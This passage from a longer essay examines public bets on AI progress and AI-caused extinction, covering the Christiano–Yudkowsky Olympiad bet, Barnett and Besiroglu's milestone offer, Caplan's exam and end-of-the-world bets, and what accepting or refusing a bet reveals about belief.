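Either man could have earned at least one bit from eight bets, but Christiano had almost nothing to gain from the Olympiad alone. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, Yudkowsky would gain only about a twentieth of a bit on average, because he would lose a little credit far more often than he would win the full bit. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

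Christiano was also uneasy about the bet because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion, and it was not clear that Yudkowsky did. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons and thought that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. If so, a win for Yudkowsky would show that Christiano had been too doubtful about AI mathematics, but would be little evidence that Yudkowsky had an insight others lacked.

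### What Christiano said a loss would change

Christiano wrote down beforehand how his views would change if an AI won gold. His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from limited to overwhelming power very quickly, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would rise from 25% to about 40%. He would also take Yudkowsky's opinion that the future is hard to predict more seriously, because he thought he understood the subject well enough for his surprise to count as evidence.

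The first change multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by about 2.3, and the second doubles the odds of transformative AI by 2040. Christiano proposed to move that far because of what gold by 2025 would show about AI, not out of respect for Yudkowsky's forecasting. He thought it would be evidence that AI was advancing quickly, and that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on slow, smooth improvement as models grew.

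He also explained what the bet would leave open. It mostly tested one of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. It would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for theorem proving. It could not show whether trends are reliable, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend. And because few people had invested in theorem proving, it could not show whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are investing heavily, which was much closer to the centre of their dispute. One reader of the post complained, "I've lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

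Christiano also said that a silver or bronze medal would not change his view, because he thought either was much more likely than gold. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would change his view in the same direction, but by less.

### Gold in 2025

In 2024 Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five, just enough for gold. Readers had been betting on the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, where the probability of a yes jumped to 93%. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won his bit.

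The one problem both models missed, problem 6, was the hardest of 2025 under Christiano's rule, so his 4% forecast held up even though his 8% forecast failed. He got no credit for this, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem. But the result was the partial one Christiano had described, for which he had promised to change his mind less. He does not appear to have said publicly how much he changed it.

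A few weeks later, the research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little about how far AI had advanced. Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale goes up to 50 for what he calls a brutal problem. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and missed one rated 50. Only one earlier Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

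AI systems could already solve problems at the level of those five. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google had announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved one rated 30 on the American national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, could solve the problem rated 25 when given several attempts, and came fairly close on the two rated 15. The models' proofs did not look especially insightful. On the easiest problem, they needed paragraphs of algebra to show that removing one line along the side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which a human can see at a glance.

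Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. The models had one chance to submit each proof, and they wrote five in ordinary language without a logical gap. A computer cannot automatically check such a proof, so the result suggested that models could meet demanding standards even where no program is available to correct them.

Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because Epoch AI was asking what the medals added to what people knew in mid-2025, while the bet was about what each man had expected in 2021 and 2022. Most of the surprise for Christiano should have come before the contest, as one system after another approached gold. He also cannot blame an easy set of problems, because he had allowed for that when he raised his figure to 8%.

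The analysis matters more for the change Christiano had promised to make to his view of hard takeoff. AI reached gold after reaching silver the year before and improving in a series of smaller steps in between, and by then large companies were putting serious effort into the problem. This was remarkably fast by the expectations of 2021, but the individual steps look a lot like the continuous progress Christiano believed in. Yudkowsky had suspected that theorem proving needed a new key idea, as computer Go once had, and not just more investment. It is debatable whether the training methods behind the 2025 models amount to such an idea, and the terms of the bet did not cover that question.

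### Grading the rest of the exchange

In a discussion thread later in 2025, a commenter who had reread part of the old chats gave a quick verdict that Christiano looked mildly better. Christiano had predicted more investment, revenue and economic impact before AGI, and a smoother improvement in AI's ability to write code. He had apparently been wrong about the chip maker Nvidia, though only in a side remark, and Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet. The commenter found the rest hard to judge because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions.

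This seems a reasonable reading, but it is weak evidence. The commenter had read only part of the material, already knew how things had turned out, and had to decide which loose remarks counted as predictions. Yudkowsky had also said that his view allowed for large investments in AI, though he expected them less strongly than Christiano did. Without numerical forecasts from both men, nobody can work out how much credit Christiano should get for expecting those investments.

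Other people in the thread disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. One argued that if models went from barely reasoning in late 2024 to surpassing the best human minds within a couple of years, his picture of a rapid rise would have held up very well. Others replied that he had once talked about a leap taking weeks or hours, and quoted him. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, remembered understanding him that way too at the time, and wished everyone had been clearer about their predictions.

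AI mathematics has since gone far beyond the Olympiad. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs in November 2026. World growth was still far below 7% a year, so the event that Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 as a sign that his view was right has arguably happened.

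Christiano had given it one chance in three. Yudkowsky's 40% and 65% were for a proof before the end of the world, but he expected little extra growth before then, so the two men's estimates cover nearly the same event. Taken at face value, they give a Bayes factor of between 1.2 and 1.95 in Yudkowsky's favour, at most about one bit. A strict judge might award less, because a human mathematician worked with the AI and the two men never agreed on whether that would count as an automated proof. Yudkowsky had warned that the hypothesis might be proved by methods still far from AGI, and Christiano had said that a proof before rapid growth would not surprise him much.

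## Which other bets about AI progress were taken, conceded or refused?

Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on almost any topic, and they then had to search for terms. Other people have published the terms first and waited to see who would accept. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong argued that there was a more than 30% chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who thought this much too high, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (a person's "timelines" are their beliefs about when AGI will arrive). They bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline:

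- an AI averages above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects
- a developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with $1 billion of computing hardware
- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with its first answer
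- an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot washes dishes and puts them away, reliably and at about human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Anyone could bet against them at even odds with a deadline of January 1, 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour with a deadline of January 1, 2030. Someone taking the 2030 bet would risk three dollars to win one, which made sense only if they were more than 75% sure that at least two of the seven milestones would happen. One reader pointed out that a person could agree with the original post's 30% chance of dangerous AI and still sensibly decline. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

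Two people accepted. A reader called Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger, an AI safety researcher, bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. A third reader mistakenly thought that replying under the post was enough to make a bet, and learned of the mistake almost a year later.

Bets like these reveal less than a pair of stated probabilities. Even odds show only that Tomás B. put the chance of two milestones above 50% and that his opponents put it below. If their probabilities were 55% and 45%, a win for Tomás B. would favour his view by 1.2 to 1, but if they were 90% and 10%, it would favour his view by 9 to 1. Barnett took the 2030 bet even though he thought from the start that he would probably lose, because at those odds he needed to win only a quarter of the time to break even. If he gave two milestones a 60% chance and Helm-Burger gave them 90%,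 a win for Helm-Burger would favour Helm-Burger's view by only 1.5 to 1.

### What Barnett learned from losing

Later in 2022, AI scores on MATH jumped. Barnett downloaded the problems and read them, which he had not done before offering the bet, and two days later he announced that he had cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He noticed that many of the problems needed only a standard formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, also came from a version of GPT-2, a small, already old model, so the jump made progress look faster than it was. He concluded that MATH had been "surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and he moved his middle estimate for AGI by only a few years.

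One reader objected that if existing models could already do more than Barnett had realised, that was itself a reason to expect AGI sooner. The reader was confident of winning even without MATH, and offered a second bet at the same odds with any similar milestone replacing it. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and did not want to do the research needed to choose a good replacement.

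Barnett conceded in March 2023, although he did not think he had strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In a retrospective under the original post, Barnett found fault with six of the seven milestones. He noted that guessing alone scores 25% on MMLU. He could have seen that he would lose on the second milestone by extending the trend in the amount of computation used in training, which had been doubling every six months. DeepMind's AlphaCode had shown that a program could pass all the APPS tests without being correct, and the distance he had set for Tesla was less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought he had been right about the milestone involving dishes.

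Each of these explanations is plausible, but all six mistakes made the milestones look harder than they were. That suggests a common cause, most obviously that Barnett and Besiroglu underestimated AI. One of them later accepted this in a comment quoted on the forecasting page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, giving the main reason as "my AI timelines were simply too long" and carelessness about the milestones as the second.

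Another reader argued that the early concession should make people believe the original post, which had dangerous AI arriving between 2025 and 2029, but the evidence is weaker than that. Suppose two milestones were certain to be met if the post was right, and 60% likely to be met if it was wrong. Meeting them would multiply the odds that the post was right by 1/0.6, which raises a 30% belief to about 42%. Barnett replied that people mean different things by AGI. His middle estimate for an AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and for one that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other delays to keep the two dates far apart.

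### Caplan's exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side, against Bryan Caplan. Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Barnett thought a D was astonishing for a kind of program that could barely handle English ten years earlier.

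Caplan and Barnett each bet $500 on whether an AI could get A's on Caplan's economics midterms. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may throw out an exam that is flawed or unfairly graded. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

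Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. Barnett gave it the same midterm and marked it himself, as harshly as he thought Caplan would. He reported in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that it scored 66 points, with 60 needed for an A. Caplan marked a separate attempt and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B within three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen his old exam, he then gave it one from a new course, and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the top score.

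Caplan still did not concede the bet, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right for an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, which would get fewer than five As about 11% of the time if the exams are independent. The bet is still open in late 2026, and he does not appear to have conceded since. Whether someone pays early is not a reliable sign of whether they have changed their mind. Caplan kept the bet going although he admitted that he had been wrong, while Barnett paid his opponents early but insisted that he had learned little about AI.

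Caplan's most informative prediction was a guess he made outside the bet, that AI would get a C, then a B, then a mixture of grades. The bet will show only whether AI passes by 2029, but the guess implied a rate of progress, and it proved wrong within three months.

### Bets that are still open

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, bet on a harder list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Others include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar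 or a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for these odds to make sense. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so he could accept the bet while expecting to lose. According to a note added to the post, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

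Brundage needs AI to manage eight of the ten tasks, so he can win only if it manages at least one of the three prize-worthy ones, which are the hardest to judge. The two men left a panel with wide discretion to decide, for example, whether a discovery is important enough for a Nobel Prize and how much human help is too much. An early forecast on Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance, but AI has advanced a great deal since. The bet remains unsettled. Marcus has not changed his mind, and in December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

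Other open bets concern the economy instead of particular abilities. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager between Caplan and Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether the change will be for better or worse. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level (which would take growth of about 7% a year) or at most half that level. Caplan decides who has won.

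*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August 2026, has the largest stakes. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within about a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $200,000 that it won't.

In the table, the side expecting more dramatic change comes first. The third column gives the probability of winning at which that side would break even on the bet.

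| Bet | Stakes | Break-even | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu, to 2026 | $500 to $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu, to 2030 | $1,500 to $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett against Caplan, to January 2029 | $500 to $500 | 50% | open |
| Brundage against Marcus, to the end of 2027 | $20,000 to $2,000 | 91% | open |
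| Karnofsky against Caplan, to the end of 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% | open |
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho, to the end of 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% | open |

So far the people who bet on faster progress have done better, but few of them were betting on catastrophe. Barnett has bet on both sides. In a 2017 comment on the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost a bet of several thousand dollars against AlphaGo winning its 2016 match with the Go champion Lee Sedol. He later told Christiano that AlphaGo was one of the systems that had caught other people off guard. His loss shows that his theory had not led him to expect AlphaGo's win. The superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, had bet on the same side, so the loss doesn't show that he understood AI any worse than they did.

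### Musk's silence

Marcus has twice challenged Elon Musk without getting a bet. In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would probably exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and other supporters brought the total to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks, of which an AI would have to do three. Marcus later used four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, and the fifth was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Wadhwa and Marcus reported that Musk had not responded, and argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said and otherwise admit that his forecasts were "off-the-cuff hunches".

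In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus replied with an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, after an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. There is no sign that Musk accepted this offer either.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's prediction about 2025 as missed. But forecasters on Metaculus have given a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI will manage at least three of the tasks on what appears to be Marcus's 2022 list. Musk may therefore have ignored one bet he would have lost and another he would have won, so his silence doesn't show whether he was right. It is at most weak evidence about whether he meant what he said. Half a million dollars was unlikely to tempt him, since it is "chump change" to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus admit, and a reply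 would have given his critics publicity.

### The question to the panel

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Yudkowsky describes putting a similar challenge to sceptics at a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were "very confident" AI could not manage within two years, and by his account they were slow to answer.

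After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The panellist felt confident that programs, which were then getting 50–60% of the puzzles right, would not reach 80–90% within two years.

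Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could say what would be impossible in ten years should have easier predictions ready about the next two. He suspected that most confident claims that AGI was far away were not based on any model of AI progress, and that people made them because they sounded sensible.

Nobody had asked the panellists for money, so the usual reasons for avoiding a bet cannot explain their hesitation. But the question was hard to answer on the spot, because a researcher has to compare a great many tasks to find the least impressive impossible one, and guess what "very confident" means. A wrong answer would also be embarrassing, and Yudkowsky notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was there and might have set his company to work on anything they named. Someone taking the question seriously should pause to think, and Yudkowsky himself gives the panel some credit for seeing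 how hard it was.

The two answers were also reasonable. A few months later a new method reached about 70% on Winograd schemas, which surprised Yudkowsky but was still below the panellist's limit. The dishes task reappeared five years later on Barnett and Besiroglu's list, as the one milestone that Barnett still defended. The story shows that the panel had been more confident about decades than about the next two years, which is odd for people who claim to know how fast a field is moving, but it doesn't show that they had no model of that progress.

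### Why people turn down bets

A sincere person can have good reasons to refuse a bet, the simplest being that the stakes are too small to justify the work. Someone who gave Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones a 70% chance of being met by 2026 could expect to make $200 on average from a $500 bet, after studying seven sets of rules and waiting more than three years. The 2030 version was worse, because even someone certain to win would have gained only a third of the stake over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. One reader complained that an index fund would pay more.

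Vague terms are another reason. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered the analyst Samo Burja $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, after hearing Burja say on a podcast that he would bet against it. Helm-Burger suggested using a Metaculus question to decide the outcome, but a reader still objected that the criteria were unclear. Even clear terms can measure the wrong thing. The economist Julian Simon won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that natural resources would become cheaper. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on Caplan's blog, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets in 1995, and Simon refused them all. Critics called this cowardice. Simon said the new measures had little to do with human well-being, the subject of his predictions.

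People may also suspect that the other side knows more. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a stranger's willingness to bet at given odds is itself information. This suspicion is reasonable when the challenger has written the terms, but it would have been mistaken in 2022 because Barnett and Besiroglu had not studied their own benchmarks closely.

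Someone who expects AI to transform or end the world soon may have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. One of Barnett's readers asked what he would gain by winning if AGI came before 2030. This objection is strongest for bets on extinction and weaker for milestones that come well before AGI. Barnett paid Helm-Burger in 2023, when the money was still useful, and Helm-Burger said he would spend it on equipment for his safety research.

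Finally, the bet may duplicate a risk the person already carries. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) argues against judging one gamble apart from everything else a person owns. An engineer who fully expects rapid AI progress might refuse to bet on it, or even bet against it as insurance, because their salary and shares already depend on AI. Helm-Burger told Burja that he could not afford a large stake because he had given up a well-paid job to work on AI safety. Leaving that job was a much larger gamble on his beliefs than any of the bets.

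The suspicious explanation is that people believe in short timelines less strongly than they claim. Barnett's offer attracted two bets on a forum where, by one reader's estimate, dozens or hundreds of members believed in short timelines. The reader wondered whether this showed a gap between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett thought most people had not noticed how weak the benchmarks were. He is probably right about many of them, but someone who is sure that AI is about to become extremely dangerous should expect high scores on MMLU without having to study it closely.

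### Telling the reasons apart

A refusal alone is weak evidence of exaggeration because sincere people also refuse so often. Suppose, for illustration, that sincere people turn down 90% of public challenges and exaggerators turn down 98%. A refusal would then favour exaggeration by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1, while an acceptance would favour sincerity by 0.10/0.02, or 5 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to credit Helm-Burger and Brundage with believing what they say without concluding much about the people who stayed silent.

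A refusal is more informative once the challenger has improved the offer to address the person's objections. If a sincere person would refuse the improved offer 40% of the time and an exaggerator 90% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds that the person is exaggerating by 2.25.

A counter-offer is the best sign of sincerity, because someone who objects only to a bet's terms can propose better ones. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI by 2029 should decline a bet that breaks even at 75%, but should gladly risk $1 to win $4 on the same event, since that bet breaks even at 20%. Moll and MacAskill negotiated this way in public. On August 14, 2026, Moll proposed a bet and MacAskill replied with his own terms. The next day, Moll asked for a clause excluding a recovery from recession, and MacAskill asked for one to prevent statisticians from diluting the result by counting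 AIs as people. They agreed on a bet within about two days.

Someone with no time or money to spare can still state a probability. Barnett refused the second bet on MATH, but he had already published his chances of winning the first, so people could see what he thought without another bet. If someone gives a confident verdict but turns down a bet, suggests no other terms and won't state a probability, listeners have much less reason to believe that person is as confident as they sound. Yudkowsky's fear that stating numbers would make his judgement worse is a possible excuse, but someone who was exaggerating could use it just as easily.

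## Can people bet on human extinction?

An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work because, if the prediction comes true, nobody will be alive to pay or collect. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030 therefore gains nothing from such a bet, even at odds of a million to one. Clearer terms might have made some of the refused bets on AI progress acceptable, but they can't solve this problem.

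People can bet on human extinction if the sceptic pays up front. The concerned person takes the money now and pays back a larger sum later if humanity is still alive. If humanity dies out, the concerned person has at least had the use of the money.

### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017 Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. He paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under their terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around" on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky also loses if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, because he was betting on AI that nobody controls.

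In the first half of 2026, Caplan found a second opponent, Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor who used to give mainly to AI safety but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Under the terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, increased in line with US consumer prices since April 2024.

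### When such a bet is worth taking

Let A be the sum the sceptic pays now, B the sum due after T years, and r the real interest rate, meaning the yearly rate after inflation. Let p be the concerned person's probability that AI will have killed everyone by then. A debt of B due in T years costs B/(1 + r)^T in today's money, and the concerned person expects to pay it with probability 1 − p. The bet is worth taking if

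A > (1 − p) × B/(1 + r)^T,

which is the same as

p > 1 − A(1 + r)^T/B.

The 2017 bet runs for almost 13 years. At a real interest rate of 3%, $100 grows to about $147 in that time, so Yudkowsky comes out ahead if his probability of extinction is above 1 − 147/200, or about 27%. At about 5.5%, $100 grows to $200, the threshold falls to zero, and the bet is just a loan. Caplan said he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he would not have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

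Colbourn has to double the money in under four years, so his bets demand a much higher probability.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid later | Length | Rate at which it is only a loan | Break-even probability at 3% | Break-even probability at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13.0 years | 5.5% | 27% | none needed |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.6 to 4 years | 19–21% | 44% | 27–30% |
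| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 44% | 29% |

The last column matters because many people can't borrow at 3%. Colbourn told Grilo's readers that banks refused him loans because he had no stable income, and that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at around 10%.

### What accepting one reveals

Neither Yudkowsky nor Colbourn bet only for the money, so these thresholds do not reliably measure their beliefs. In the 2017 comment where he admitted losing money on AlphaGo, Yudkowsky explained that he had asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival because Caplan kept winning bets and Yudkowsky kept losing them. He stressed that the idea did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance." The best-known bet on extinction therefore began partly as a joke, and it is poor evidence that Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 27%.

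Colbourn was more serious. In 2024 he thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom, and he told Grilo's readers that he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay, just above the 44% threshold. But he said his main reason for betting was to make doom less likely, by getting money to PauseAI early and showing how worried he was. He also expected his investments to more than double over the period if humanity survived. Someone who can double their money that quickly should accept Grilo's terms even if they think extinction is impossible.

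Taking the sceptic's side reveals even less about a person's beliefs. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. But he expected his investments to earn 5%, and by his own calculation the bet was worth taking if he had just a 60% chance of being repaid in full. So someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2027, and who trusted Colbourn completely, could sensibly have taken Grilo's side. At least one reader who was worried about AI offered to do so. Colbourn would have preferred to bet against someone who wanted to speed AI up.

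If humanity is still alive in 2030, that will favour Caplan over someone who gave extinction a 44% chance. The likelihood ratio will be 1/0.56, or about 1.8 to 1, which is less than one bit of evidence. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record the result. A public list of settled extinction bets will therefore show the sceptics winning every time, whether the risk was 1% or 40%.

An older deal comes closer to testing the claim that superhuman AI is dangerous. A commenter under Caplan's post said that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of both things happening is below 1%. He loses nothing if such an AI takes longer than he expected. The word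 "aligned" could make the bet hard to settle, because if a superintelligent AI left everyone alive, many people would conclude that it was aligned.

### Collateral and default

Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen have repeatedly challenged people worried about AI to bet money on their fears. Critics argued in 2026 that it makes little sense for either side to have the sceptic pay up front. If extinction comes, the worried person has had only a short time to spend the money, and extra money is of little use just before the end. The sceptic, meanwhile, has no particular reason to expect that the worried person will have any of it left to repay if humanity survives.

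Setting the repayment aside would defeat the concerned person's purpose in betting, which is to have more money to use before a possible extinction. To be sure of having €20,000 in January 2028, Colbourn would have needed to set aside about €17,900 in 2024, assuming that it earned 3% after inflation. Since the bet provided only €10,000, he would have had €7,900 less to use before the end of 2027 than without the bet. One of Grilo's readers, agreeing with a point of Yudkowsky's, saw no obvious financial gain for Colbourn on those terms.

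Without collateral, the sceptic has to trust someone who may expect to be dead before the debt is due. Colbourn, who offered to bet up to $250,000 in total, had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract using his house as security probably could not be enforced. A third party could hold the money, but both sides would have to trust the third party. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have required a deposit much larger than the debt, in case prices fell. He really wanted people to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved.

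A reader objected that a good reputation matters little to someone who expects the world to end within four years. Colbourn answered that people had created the danger by pursuing short-term gains at everyone else's expense. Grilo found him more trustworthy because his motive was altruistic, and expected to receive about 90% of the benefit. Trust is a reasonable basis for a bet between two people, but relying on it limits extinction bets to sceptics who already think well of the person they are betting against.

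### Two attempted repairs

One suggestion is to decide the bet on the agreed date but let the loser pay a year later. The concerned person could then spend everything beforehand and, if the world survived, use the extra year to earn the money back. No money would have to be set aside, but the sceptic would be making a longer, unsecured loan. An extra year would lower the interest rate on Grilo's bet from 21% to about 16%. The concerned person might also struggle to earn anything if AI did most of the work.

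The other suggestion is to bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on building data centres or a binding US-China agreement on advanced AI. If a concerned person bets that a moratorium will pass and it does, she wins money she expects to live long enough to spend. If it doesn't pass, she loses money she had less use for.

Suppose Ann thinks a moratorium has a 30% chance of passing. She also thinks she has an 80% chance of living to spend her winnings if it passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't. By her estimates, the chance that it passes and she survives is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that it doesn't pass and she survives is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If money matters to her only while she is alive, she should pay up to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or about 46 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes.

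This gives Ann a good reason to bet, but an outsider who saw her pay 45 cents would think she considered a moratorium much more likely than she does. Without knowing her true forecast of the policy, the outsider couldn't work out her probability of extinction either. It is also unclear when money would be most useful to someone who wants to spend it on preventing catastrophe. She might need it most after a moratorium narrowly fails. A large bet on a moratorium would also reward other people for blocking it. A sceptic who thinks AGI is far away may have no opinion about whether a moratorium will pass, so this kind of bet doesn't set the two camps against each other.

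### Borrowing and saving

A prepaid bet is much like a loan, so Caplan asks why people worried about extinction don't simply borrow. In his 2026 post, he writes that he has never met a worried person who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, though he thinks anyone who took such a pessimistic view seriously obviously would.

The textbook theory of saving partly supports Caplan. Suppose a person has 40 years to plan for, discounts the future by 1% a year out of impatience, and values an extra dollar half as much when she is twice as rich. If she comes to believe that there is a 10% chance of extinction in each decade, she should raise her spending now by about a fifth. At 50% a decade, she should spend 2.7 times as much. Caplan's challenge is therefore strong against people who are very pessimistic about the next ten years, but much weaker against someone who is worried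 about a 10% risk.

However, the calculation assumes she can borrow freely against decades of future earnings, which few banks would allow. It also assumes she wants to spend the money on herself. Colbourn had taken out a loan against his cryptocurrency, but he put the money from Grilo's bet into a campaign to stop AI development. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but avoidable may do better to plan for the futures in which it can still be avoided, and they would have fewer resources in those futures if they were deep in debt.

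People who expect extinction can also save less, which requires no lender, and at least one prominent pessimist has done so. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If he is wrong, he will be poorer in old age, so his decision is better evidence of sincerity than a $100 bet. It is not evidence that he is right, and no catastrophe has occurred during the decade in which he made no contributions.

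### Cowen's challenge to trade

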